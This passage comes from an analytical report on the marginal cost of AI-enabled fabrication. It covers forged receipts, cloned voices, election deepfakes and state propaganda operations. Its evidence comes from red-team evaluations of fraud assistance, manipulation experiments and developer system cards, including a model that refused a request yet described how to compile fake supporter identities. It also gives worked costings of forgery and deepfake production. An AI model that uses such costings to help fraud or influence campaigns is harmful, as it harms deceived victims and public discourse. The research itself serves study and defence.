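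Kramer chose a real local number for his deceptive calls because people would be more likely to answer, but this also let recipients reach a second source. At 6:17 p.m., two minutes after the calls were scheduled to start, a man who had just received one called that number and reached its owner. By the next morning, the owner had reported the calls to the state's Department of Justice.

The effect of a checker on cost can be written as

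cost per accepted forgery = (c + k) / R

where c is the cost of making the document, k is the cost of making everything else agree, and R is the chance that the forgery passes every check. Suppose an employee whose time is worth $30 an hour forges a receipt for a $60 meal. The times, the chances and the accomplice's fee below are assumptions, chosen to show how the cost behaves.

| What the company checks | Cost of one attempt | Chance of passing | Cost per accepted receipt |
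|---|---|---|---|
| A quick look | $1.00 | 95% | $1.05 |
| The file's metadata as well | $3.50 | 76% | $4.61 |
| The payment record as well | $23.50 | 76% | $30.92 |

In the last row, the employee needs a card payment that matches the receipt, and pays an accomplice at the restaurant $20 to arrange one. The forgery now costs half of what it brings in. If AI made the receipt for free, the cost would fall by only $1.32. A signed record of where a file came from would also have to match the forgery.

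The formula leaves out punishment, which matters more than any of these costs to a forger whose name is on the claim. If an employee would lose a job worth $20,000 by getting caught, submitting a fake $60 receipt that costs $1 to make is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below about 0.29%. Making the forgery free would raise that threshold only to 0.30%. The employee's decision should therefore depend heavily on the chance that somebody checks, and hardly at all on the price of the software.

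An applicant who uses invented names loses only the cost of the attempt if a bank rejects a forged identity document and nobody can trace the sender. At $1 an attempt and one success in 50, each accepted document costs $50, and halving the price of the document halves that figure. Cheap documents should therefore increase fraud most where forgers can try repeatedly and anonymously. A company can remove both advantages by making each applicant appear in person.

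Checks of research data vary just as widely. A reader who sees only a table of results can check little more than whether the numbers look plausible, and a language model can produce plausible numbers for almost nothing. If a journal asks for raw instrument files and dated laboratory notes, the forger has to fabricate many records that are consistent with each other. AI can help with those too, so the cost rises most when another laboratory repeats the experiment, because forged files can't change what that laboratory finds.

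### The four types compared

The table compares these costs and marks a gap where the evidence includes no figure. The largest gaps are the prices of current image and video tools and the cost of forging each type of content before AI.

| Content type | Cost before generative AI | Cost now | Usual scrutiny | Remaining labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | An impersonator or a skilled editor; price: gap | $1 and under 20 minutes in 2024; cloning from $5 a month in 2025; 2026 price: gap | A listener on the phone, sometimes detection software | Writing the script, finding a sample of the voice, choosing the best result, placing the calls |
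| Image | Staging or photo editing; price: gap. A false caption on a real picture: almost nothing | About 15 cents of selection on assumed rates; 2026 generation price: gap | A few seconds in a feed | Choosing an image and fitting it to a believable story |
| Video | Actors, filming and editing; price: gap | A student's time and online tools, or a paid service; hours and 2026 price: gap | Casual viewers, then journalists if it spreads | Finding source pictures, matching voice and face, discarding faulty clips |
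| Receipts and claims photographs | Manual editing or staging; price: gap | About $1 of labour for a receipt on assumed rates; measured cost: gap | A quick look, or a comparison with metadata and payments | Making outside records agree |
| Identity papers, court exhibits and research data | Gap | Gap | Official registers, witnesses or raw files | Obtaining records or cooperation that the forger does not control |

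## What have red-team and uplift studies measured?

Measuring the marginal cost of a fabrication requires timing people as they make one. Very few misuse studies do this. The main exception is the work of Heiding and colleagues, who timed spear-phishing. Most of the evidence comes from red-team studies, in which researchers play the attacker, and from experiments on how people respond to AI. These studies measure four different things, which the table illustrates with invented results for a scam letter.

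| What the study measures | How researchers measure it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Send harmful requests and count refusals | The model writes 30 of 100 letters |
| Advantage over a web search | Compare the answers with what a search finds | 10 of the 30 contain something a search would have missed |
| Labour saved | Time people with and without AI until their work meets a fixed standard | A good enough letter takes 10 minutes instead of 40 |
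| Deception | Show the letters to people and count who believes them | 15 readers in 100 reply |

Only the labour measurement, with the model's fees added, gives the marginal cost. The other results may not reflect it. A model that writes every scam letter on request saves nothing if the fraudster already has a template that works as well, while one that refuses all such requests may still save hours by translating a scam letter that looks like ordinary correspondence. The share of readers fooled doesn't measure labour either, because a letter that fools 15 in 100 could have taken a minute or a week to write.

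Compliance is the easiest of the four to measure, and developers report it routinely. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of the company's Claude models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations modelled on influence operations, the rates fell to 94% and 90%, respectively. A propagandist who read these results would probably choose another company's model, and the results don't measure how much work that model would save.

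Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a conversation in which a user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but in its refusals it described how someone could put such a list together. Anthropic noted that this description could itself reduce the effort of making one.

### Fraud requests to 14 models

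The largest public test of AI help with fraud is *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers worked with police and policy experts on three scenarios: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and sent two fixed requests per stage. They graded 20,088 responses from 14 models.

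Each response got a score from 1 to 6 for "actionability", meaning how close it came to something a criminal could use. The scores also roughly indicate how much work remains, which the last column describes.

| Score | What the model provided | Share of responses | Labour left for the fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A refusal, no response or generic information | 88.5% | Nearly all of it |
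| 3 | A customised draft that needs refinement | 5.9% | Correcting and finishing |
| 4 | Material ready for immediate use | 5.6%, including scores 5 and 6 | Using the material |
| 5 | A tool that carries out tasks under human oversight | Very few | Supervision |
| 6 | A tool that needs minimal human direction | Very few | Occasional instructions |

For two open-weight models whose safeguards had been stripped out by further training, the share scoring 4 or more was 22.5%.

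These shares look like usable rates. By Musser's rule of thumb, a model saves money only if it speeds up review more than about 18-fold at a usable rate of 5.6%, or 4.4-fold at 22.5%. At Musser's midpoint speed-up of 6, the models without safeguards would save money, but the average model wouldn't.

That calculation probably understates how useful the models are. Many of the requests were for plans or background knowledge, which wouldn't usually produce a ready-made letter. A fraudster can also reuse a good script on many victims. If each request takes two minutes and one in 18 produces a usable script, finding one takes about 36 minutes, but the fraudster doesn't have to repeat the search for each victim.

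Nobody timed the remaining work, so turning a draft with a score of 3 into finished material might take two minutes or an afternoon. Mai and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1, as the grader. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it agreed with the experts at 0.72 on actionability, compared with 0.85 between the experts. One response that scored 4 gave advice on a backstory for a romance scammer's dating profile, but it told the user to be honest and not to invent a persona. Mai and colleagues read this as a remnant of safety training, but it also suggests that a response rated "ready to use" can still need some editing.

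The scores depended more on how readily a model complied than on how capable it was. When the requests hid their criminal purpose, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 without safeguards had the highest predicted average for actionability (3.26), and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, had the lowest (1.45). Newer and larger models did not generally score higher. The 88.5% figure therefore depends partly on which models the institute picked.

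Mai and colleagues also graded whether each answer was more useful than a web search, and 67.5% were not. Experts estimated what a search would find without running one, which Mai and colleagues list as a limitation. About a quarter of the responses scored 3 on this scale, for organising information more efficiently than manual research would. That saves research time, although again the amount is unknown.

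Mai and colleagues conclude that text models offer "relatively minimal uplift" through the information they provide, unless criminals work hard to get around safeguards. The models could still save criminals a lot of labour. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed already knew how to run the scam. They used ChatGPT for friendly messages, which contain no criminal information but make up most of the job.

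The test covers only text and models from 2025 or earlier, and its scenarios do not include forged documents. Mai and colleagues call for future evaluations to include comparisons with human performance. They also cite Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument that capability tests may misjudge risk when they ignore cost reduction.

### Ten hours of fake news for £100

Fenimore Harper, a British media research firm, recorded how much time and money it spent making deepfakes. Its founder, Marcus Beard, had led the UK government's digital work against misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2024, before the general election, the firm made nine deepfakes using cheap, widely available tools. Two showed the party leaders Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer telling people to stay at home. The other seven imitated television news, radio and podcasts, and reported an invented scandal about one of the two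 leaders.

Fenimore Harper's *Red Team Report* keeps a running total for the work on a clip.

| Step | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 5 | nothing |
| Finding real footage | 5 | nothing |
| Cloning the voice and making the audio | 10 | 80p |
| Matching the lips to the audio | 1 | 16p |
| Total | 21 | 96p |

Much of this is a fixed cost, because a cloned voice can read any number of scripts. Once the voice was cloned, 30 seconds of fake news cost 16p and took 80 seconds to generate. The report's summary puts the cost at less than £1 for all nine clips, but a later page puts it at less than £1 per clip. The second figure fits the prices better, since nine clips at 16p already come to £1.44.

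The headline claim, that anyone with £100 and a laptop could create ten hours of deepfaked news, is a projection. It assumes 1,200 clips made within an hour. At 16p and 80 seconds of processing each, the clips would cost £192 and take nearly 27 hours, so the operator would have to run about 27 jobs at once to finish within the hour. The £192 total is more than the claimed £100, but it is still very little for ten hours of video.

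The missing labour matters more. The clips had blurry mouths, fell out of sync and sometimes cut off mid-sentence, and Fenimore Harper suggests hiding these faults with editing and extra footage. If this editing took five minutes a clip at Musser's midpoint wage of $5.47 an hour, it would cost about 46 cents per clip, more than twice the 16p fee. Editing 1,200 clips would take 100 hours.

Nobody tested the clips on viewers. Fenimore Harper concluded that creating convincing false content is trivial, but acknowledged on the same page that people can still detect video deepfakes by eye and predicted that operators will choose quantity over quality. It also found AI images too flawed to support a false story, so it used real footage, and it expected misleading use of authentic pictures to be the bigger threat. The price of a convincing clip therefore depends on what share of the 16p clips would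 convince viewers, which the exercise didn't measure. If one in 20 did, a convincing clip would cost £3.20 in fees.

### One liar in each group

Unlike Fenimore Harper's exercise, *Sword and Shield* (Lim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) included an audience. Twenty-five people in Singapore played a forum-based adaptation of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. Each group of five had one "disinformer", one moderator and three ordinary users. The disinformer had to push an assigned position, such as conscripting women, and post at least one falsehood in each of four rounds. All the players had a chatbot without safeguards and could search the web.

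After each round, the group voted on who the disinformer was. Across 20 votes, the groups named the right person outright five times and in a tie once. Everyone knew who the moderator was, so random guessing among the other four would have been right about five times. But the votes are a poor measure of deception, because one group started taking turns accusing people to share out the prize money, and in another an ordinary user kept claiming to be the disinformer.

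Advice on how to play the role accounted for 27% of the disinformers' chatbot use, background information for 20% and true facts for 18%, each a larger share than writing falsehoods. One disinformer gave up on the chatbot's fake news because it was too exaggerated, and wrote the lies by hand. Another valued the chatbot for being faster than web searches, and said it eased the guilt of arguing for something they didn't believe.

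This second disinformer wanted a real statistic to falsify, but the chatbot gave them life expectancies of 8.0 and 8.5 years. They changed these to 80 and 85 years, which turned out to be accurate.

Careless use of the chatbot seems to have raised suspicion when readers were alert. The disinformer whose group suspected them in every round had begun by pasting in responses without checking that they were relevant. Another group eventually noticed how often one player's posts read like AI. A third disinformer rewrote the output into half-truths and was never caught. In the experiments on obscure propaganda, editing made readers only slightly more likely to believe the text, but those readers had no reason to look for a liar. The game had just five disinformers, so it can only suggest that the value of editing depends on how suspicious the audience is.

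Lim and colleagues present their work as exploratory, and it can't measure how much labour a chatbot saves. Every player had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. The rounds also had fixed lengths, so the disinformers couldn't finish early.

### Trials that randomise the targets

A search of studies from 2025 and 2026 found no trial that randomly assigned people to use either AI or ordinary tools for a deception task and recorded how many hours they spent. Such a trial may exist but be unpublished or described differently. Most existing randomised experiments assign the targets of deception, rather than the deceivers, to different conditions.

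Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* studied 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of them read information cards slanted towards one side of a question about policy, investment or health. The rest discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. On policy, the chats changed beliefs more than the cards did and led more people to sign a petition. On health, the results were mixed, and one version of the model did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views.

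In some chats, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy chats, these instructions raised the share of its messages containing such tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but they did not change significantly more beliefs. Counting manipulative messages is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people's beliefs change. The experiment compared Gemini with cards, not with a paid person, so it does not measure how much the model would save on labour.

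*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) pairs some participants with a human persuader and others with GPT-5, and the persuader sometimes argues for a false claim. In both this study and the week of texting that Gressel and colleagues organised, the AI replaces the person instead of helping them, so neither tests a worker using a chatbot. That combination might do better than either alone, or it might cost more than the chatbot and do no better.

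*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that scam scenarios written by people, with advice from anti-fraud specialists, succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best scenarios written by a language model. The models' scams included requests for implausible sums, with no build-up, and references to details that did not exist.

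Taken at face value, these rates mean the AI scenarios were cheaper per success if each cost less than 37% as much as a human-written one, which was almost certainly the case. But the study doesn't report how many hours the scenarios took to write, and the targets were AI agents, which may be fooled by different things than people are. The models were also given only a topic and a difficulty level, while the human writers had expert help.

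### A developer's thresholds for labour

Anthropic's safety framework comes closest to expressing misuse as a share of human labour. It has two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. For Tier 2, it has to run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build trust with people and change their beliefs over time.

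In one test, Anthropic gives a model simulated social media platforms and a campaign to run over several weeks, either to discourage a candidate's voters or to inflame social divisions. The model can open accounts, post and track results, while the simulation bans accounts and limits how fast the model can post. Anthropic uses a version with reduced safety training because the released models refuse the task.

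| Model | Discouraging voters, score out of 32 | Inflaming divisions, score out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

In April, Anthropic said its best models would still need "substantial human direction", based on an earlier version of the test. By September, Mythos 5.1 was scoring in the range the company associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model was close to the maximum score, and the people it was trying to influence were simulated by Claude. Such a test can't establish whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief.

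That seems a fair reading of the evidence on deception. The evidence on labour is better, since a model that handles bans and posting limits for weeks is doing work that troll farms pay staff to do. Still, the share of steps a model automates doesn't show how many hours it saves. Choosing the audience might take an afternoon and writing the replies a month, so automating half of the steps could save 10% of the hours or 90%. Anthropic doesn't report a human team's time on the same campaign or the model fees, so the scores can't be converted into a cost.

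### The missing experiment

Researchers have run this kind of trial for biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, lists several from 2023 to 2026. In one, researchers randomly assigned 15 teams to web access alone or web access plus a language model, and found no significant uplift. In a 2026 study of 57 novices, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded from a pilot that researchers can measure real uplift in laboratory work.

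Deception has been studied less than laboratory work, although it should be easier to study because the task needs only a desk. This is probably partly because developers' threat models concentrate on weapons and cyber attacks. Ethics is another obstacle, because participants have to read the lies. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers generated 2,000 false claims and had simulated readers rate them, partly because they thought it wrong to show human participants so much deliberately persuasive falsehood.

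A proper cost study would randomly assign writers to AI or ordinary tools and give them the same job, such as writing false news stories about an invented town. The researchers would log every hour and fee, including time spent on discarded drafts. Readers who didn't know how a story was made would then say whether they believed its main claim. The researchers would set the standard for a convincing story in advance, for example that at least half of these readers believe the claim after 30 seconds. A separate group would rate the claims without reading the stories, because some people would believe them anyway.

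Suppose each group works for 400 hours at $20 an hour, and the AI costs 10 cents a story.

| Invented result | Ordinary tools | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stories written | 480 | 2,400 |
| Share that meet the standard | 50% | 40% |
| Stories that meet the standard | 240 | 960 |
| Cost per story that meets the standard | $33.33 | $8.58 |

The cost of a convincing story has fallen by 74%, but a researcher who counted only output would report a fivefold gain, and one who tested only belief would report that AI stories are less convincing. If the logs separate reviewing from writing, researchers can also use the same trial to estimate the review speed-up, which Musser had to take from data on programmers.

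A study's choice of ordinary tools could affect its result more than its choice of model. If the control group had to write from scratch, without the copying and recaptioning available to real propagandists, the study would overstate the benefit of AI. Keeping AI out of the control group is also getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants may use chatbots at home, especially if they can earn a bonus. Supervised sessions would prevent most of this AI use. A third group with an older open-weight model would show what the newest model adds.

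Finding enough readers should be feasible. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 people each read five paragraphs and gave their views before and after. That is nearly 40,000 readings, enough for about 50 readers on each of 800 stories. Writers are scarcer. Stories by the same person tend to succeed or fail together, so 400 hours from 50 writers would be much stronger evidence than the same hours from five.

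Readers would have to consent and learn the truth afterwards, which would make them more suspicious than people scrolling through a feed. Fewer stories would then meet the standard, so the study would overestimate the dollar cost of convincing ordinary readers. The ratio between the two groups' costs should be more accurate, provided that suspicion hurts both kinds of story equally. It might hurt chatbot stories more if wary readers are quicker to notice a chatbot's style than a hurried writer's clumsiness.

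## What did propaganda operations do when writing became cheaper?

Until someone runs that trial, the closest substitute is a real operation that switched to AI partway through. DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet, did so in September 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared its articles from before and after the switch. Daily output rose 2.4-fold, and the articles were not measurably less persuasive.

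The operators built DC Weekly from a commercial website template, invented its journalists and updated it constantly. Most of its articles were probably there to make the site look like a working newsroom. The operators wanted readers to trust a much smaller number of invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, and the site helped spread more than a dozen of them. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the invented story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

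### From copying to rewriting

Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles word for word from a few partisan outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT, and sometimes replaced the outlet's name with their own. From then on they had OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The change is easy to date because the wording stopped matching anything else online and the model's own notes began to appear in published articles, which evidently nobody had read properly. One article included a note that GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions weren't necessarily those of Fox News.

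Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, or about 94 a day.

| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output, relative to the busier months before AI | 1 | 2.4 |
| Average mix of topics within an article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

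The last four rows show average scores for June and October, between 0 and 1, from a language model that judged whether each article fitted the topic. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, which could have raised several of the October scores, but the increases for guns and crime remained after Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

The rise in output is harder to interpret because the site had slowed down sharply in the two months before the switch. Wack and colleagues avoided the most obvious error by using the busier months before the slump as their baseline. They also found a significant jump in weekly output at the date of the switch, but this is weaker evidence because part of the jump was probably a recovery from the slump. The slump may also mean that something else was changing at the site, such as its staff or budget, and they acknowledge that they can't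 exclude other internal changes.

The evidence for a wider range of topics is also weaker than it looks. The topic-mix score measures how many topics each article combines, averaged over all the articles. A site that ran one article on guns, one on farming and one on football would score close to zero, even though it covered a wide range. The change in sources is better evidence, because the operators had relied on a few partisan outlets that covered few subjects, and with GPT-3 they could also use mainstream American news and articles in Russian.

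That change probably explains much of the extra output too. The operators probably had enough labour for copying, since a simple script can copy 200 articles a day as easily as 80. But they may have lacked articles worth copying, because few outlets published in English with the slant they wanted. GPT-3 could translate a Russian article or add hostility towards NATO to an American one. It also scored source articles for importance, which may have saved an editor some time choosing them.

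No one outside the operation has seen DC Weekly's costs. At Musser's midpoint wage of $5.47 an hour and half an hour per article, paying people to rewrite 94 articles a day would have cost about $257 a day. A language model would have cost 19 cents a day at the rate the Ohio site paid in 2024. But the operators had previously copied articles almost for free instead of paying for rewrites, so switching to a language model probably raised the cost per article slightly. In return they got original wording, translation and slant, which had been too expensive to buy from people. The new wording only partly hid the copying, because researchers could still match many articles to their sources by facts, quotations and pictures.

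To test persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, showed them to Americans and analysed responses from 880 people. Articles from both periods substantially increased readers' agreement with the main claim. The older articles had a slightly larger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

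The older articles came from established partisan outlets, so GPT-3 had a reasonable standard to match. However, the experiment used only ten articles per period and covered one subject. It also tested the site's everyday articles rather than the invented stories that the site existed to spread. The 2.4-fold increase is likewise in the total number of articles, so it is not evidence that the operators invented more stories about yachts.

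### Overwhelming the fact-checkers

Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign, can do damage with fakes that nobody believes. Its operators email newsrooms fake videos, screenshots and pictures of graffiti and ask them to check whether the material is real. *Operation Overload*, an early report by CheckFirst, the Finnish software company that named the campaign, counted more than 800 targeted organisations. CheckFirst concluded that the operators wanted to waste journalists' time and perhaps to get the campaign's claims repeated in published debunkings. If 800 newsrooms each spent ten minutes on one fake, they would lose 133 hours of work in total. Harm from such a campaign should rise fairly directly with output, at least until newsrooms learn to ignore the emails.

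CheckFirst's third report on the operation, written with the nonprofit Reset Tech, describes a surge in output, with more than 700 emails and nearly 600 different fakes since September 2024. The operators misused the identities of over 180 people and institutions. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* puts the count at 587 fakes in eight months, most of them made with AI. The researchers attributed the increase to free consumer tools, which let the operators produce several versions of the same story and work in more languages.

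Still, 587 fakes in eight months is about two and a half a day, which a small team of video editors could probably manage without AI. Some of the increase may also reflect better monitoring, since researchers find more fakes when they watch more platforms and more newsrooms forward their emails. The cloned voices are stronger evidence that AI saved labour. According to ISD's *Stolen voices*, in the first three months of 2025 the campaign posted at least 135 items on X, aimed at ten countries, and used AI to imitate the voices of real experts. Without AI, the operators would have had to find an impersonator for each expert or leave the voice out.

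### Staff numbers in China

If operators had used AI mainly to cut costs, their payrolls should have shrunk. The best evidence on staffing comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company whose internal documents leaked in 2025. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that it employed nearly 1,000 people. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University, who studied the 399 leaked pages, describe a system that collects social media data, builds psychological profiles and uses a language model to run "personas", invented people whose conversation adapts to a particular target. Defense One (2025) reports that the files included dossiers on 2,000 American public figures and that the company has run campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan.

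GoLaxy was offering individual attention, which is very expensive to provide by hand. Paying people $5.47 an hour to spend an hour a day on each of those 2,000 Americans would cost about $4 million a year. But a dossier on someone doesn't mean a persona ever approached them, and The Record's account includes no figures for how many people the personas reached or persuaded.

Some of the documents' claims should also be discounted as advertising, because NewsDay's *Inside China's surveillance and propaganda industries* reports that the documents include pitch decks, brochures and sales targets. GoLaxy denied the allegations when The New York Times asked about them. Its public business is collecting data and analysing public opinion for Chinese companies and the government, so many of the 1,000 employees may have had nothing to do with propaganda.

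A second Chinese case shows more clearly how staff and AI worked side by side. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. According to those reports, the operators had thousands of fake accounts and ran Chinese AI models themselves, but still employed hundreds of staff. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and later reports suggested that the operators had gone ahead without it.

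### What operators ask ChatGPT for

OpenAI can see what its users request, while outside researchers usually have to guess this from the published text. The operations in its 2026 reports differ widely in how they combined ChatGPT with other work.

| Operation | Main uses of ChatGPT | Work done by other means | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone: Argentina, about a jailed Russian cult leader | Comments, articles, translation | Running pages that posed as news outlets | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post; some articles in regional news outlets |
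| No Bell: sub-Saharan Africa | Articles and social media posts | Placing articles under an invented academic's name | About 3,000 followers for one page; articles on African news sites |
| Fish Food: linked to the Russian network Rybar | Translation, posts, batches of comments | Building accounts with large followings | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch |
| International Burke Institute: a false think tank | Promotional posts and replies | Copying academic articles, compiling a "sovereignty index" | Few views for typical posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most Telegram channels |
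| Dark Clark: Russian, in Latin America | Internal reports, some forged leaks and audio scripts | Hiring local researchers for a false research centre | False claims that led to fact-checks and official denials |
| Bogus Bylines: Iranian | Improving articles, pitching editors, comments | Getting outlets to publish seven invented journalists | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; little response to comments |

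Much of this work is translation or writing in a foreign language. The Argentine campaign translated Russian articles into Argentinian Spanish, and the operators behind the International Burke Institute asked ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. Two of the campaigns also tried to hide their use of AI by removing em-dashes, which readers associate with chatbots. In one case, this left a garbled sentence on a Ghanaian news site.

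Comments that took little effort to produce reached few people in most of these campaigns. Articles spread further when an operator persuaded a real news outlet to publish them. OpenAI rates impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. The campaigns in Argentina and Africa reached the low end of Category 4 because of the articles they placed, despite having almost no following on social media.

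Fish Food allows an unusually direct comparison of posts that cost the same to write. Its operator generated seven posts from one request, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most-viewed post came from an account with over 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the AI-written content. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, but its post got about 2,600 times as many views, so something else may also have helped, but six posts are too few to show what.

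OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers Dark Clark, the campaign with the highest rating, and an Iranian campaign. Dark Clark was the first operation that OpenAI had placed in Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), and its operators apparently used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. People in Latin America did much of the research for its false research centre, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's judgement that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", though AI made some of the work easier.

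Easier reporting saves labour but doesn't produce more fabrications. It also fits Musser's suspicion that propaganda offices care about more than efficiency, since staff who must impress a superior will use some of the time they save to describe their successes. Investigators should be cautious about those descriptions because they are written to impress.

OpenAI's reports have a large gap because they cover only the use of its own models. The operator of the African campaign also used Google's Gemini for images, and the Chinese police operation ran its own models. Dark Clark's operators may therefore have produced campaign material with another company's model. Operators who avoid ChatGPT entirely, including any who run a fully automated campaign on open-weight models, will not appear in these reports. OpenAI is also more likely to catch careless users than careful ones.

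The pattern has nevertheless been fairly stable. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said in a 2024 story carried by the radio station LAist that AI gave operators more volume and better translations but didn't solve their main problem, which was distribution. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a Chinese-linked campaign that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, and found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

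### Nearly a quarter of Full Fact's checks

Investigations of individual campaigns can't establish how common AI-made falsehoods have become. Fact-checkers see a broader range of material, including falsehoods from pranksters, fraudsters and people seeking advertising money. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported in *What's the harm?* (October 2026) that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked.

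The increase has been large but perhaps not steady. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that Full Fact suspected AI in four checks in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. The charity published just over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, or about 63 a month, according to its annual report (Full Fact, 2026). If October 2025 was a typical month, 27 would be over 40% of that month's total, well above the share reported a year later. Either that month was unusual or the figures measure different things.

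AI's share of fact checks can differ from its share of all falsehoods, because fact-checkers choose what to check. Full Fact looks for claims that matter to the public, and a dramatic fake video may attract its attention sooner than a misleading statistic. Suppose 1,000 falsehoods circulate, of which 100 are AI-made. If fact-checkers examine 20% of the AI-made ones and 7% of the rest, they publish 83 checks, and 24% of those concern AI. They would publish the same number of checks, with the same share about AI, if 500 of the falsehoods were AI-made and they examined 4% of those and 12.6% of the rest.

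Full Fact's count probably misses a good deal of AI-written text, because a false paragraph seldom shows whether a person or a model wrote it, while a video may contain a visible fault or a generator's watermark. The count also includes each falsehood only once, so a video with 50 views counts as much as one with five million. According to Gulf Today, misleading use of genuine information remains more common in Full Fact's work than outright fabrication.

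Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, analysed 112 items that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 94 gave a substantially false or misleading impression, and the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. The researchers judged that 46 items (41%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to harm, such as unrest, damage to health or losses from fraud, and that the other 66 had little or no such potential.

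Those judgements concern potential harm, and the researchers did not measure how many people acted on an item. They also describe the 112 items as a snapshot, so 41% is not an estimate for AI-made falsehoods in general. The collection includes false statements from chatbots, some of which were presumably unintentional. Even so, the collection gives a reason not to treat every additional AI-made falsehood as equally harmful. If most of the growth came from harmless falsehoods, the total number could double while the harm rose much less.

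### Where the savings went

No published case shows an operator spending less because of AI. This is weak evidence that spending hasn't fallen, since investigators rarely see an operation's accounts and have no staff numbers from before AI to compare with GoLaxy's. Spending can also fall while output rises. At Musser's midpoints, a team of people and a language model cuts the cost of a post from 36 cents to 9.4 cents, so an operator could publish 2.4 times as many posts, matching DC Weekly's increase, and still spend 37% less on writing them. But the operations whose size is known don't look cheap. The Chinese police operation had hundreds of staff, and the most ambitious plan in the Fish Food case had an annual budget of up to $600,000.

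The strongest evidence is that propaganda operations worked in more languages. Translation and foreign-language writing appear in almost every campaign OpenAI described, and DC Weekly made use of Russian articles. The next strongest is that operations produced more. Output clearly rose at DC Weekly and Operation Overload, though it is uncertain how much AI contributed to either increase. Quality improved mainly in ways that help an operator avoid notice, such as original wording and fewer foreign phrases, and DC Weekly's readers were no more persuaded than before.

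Operators also did not always use cheap generated text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 articles from the International Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A language model could have written replacements for a few cents each, but copying was free, and real scholarship probably made the false institute look more credible.

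## If content is nearly free, what limits a disinformation campaign?

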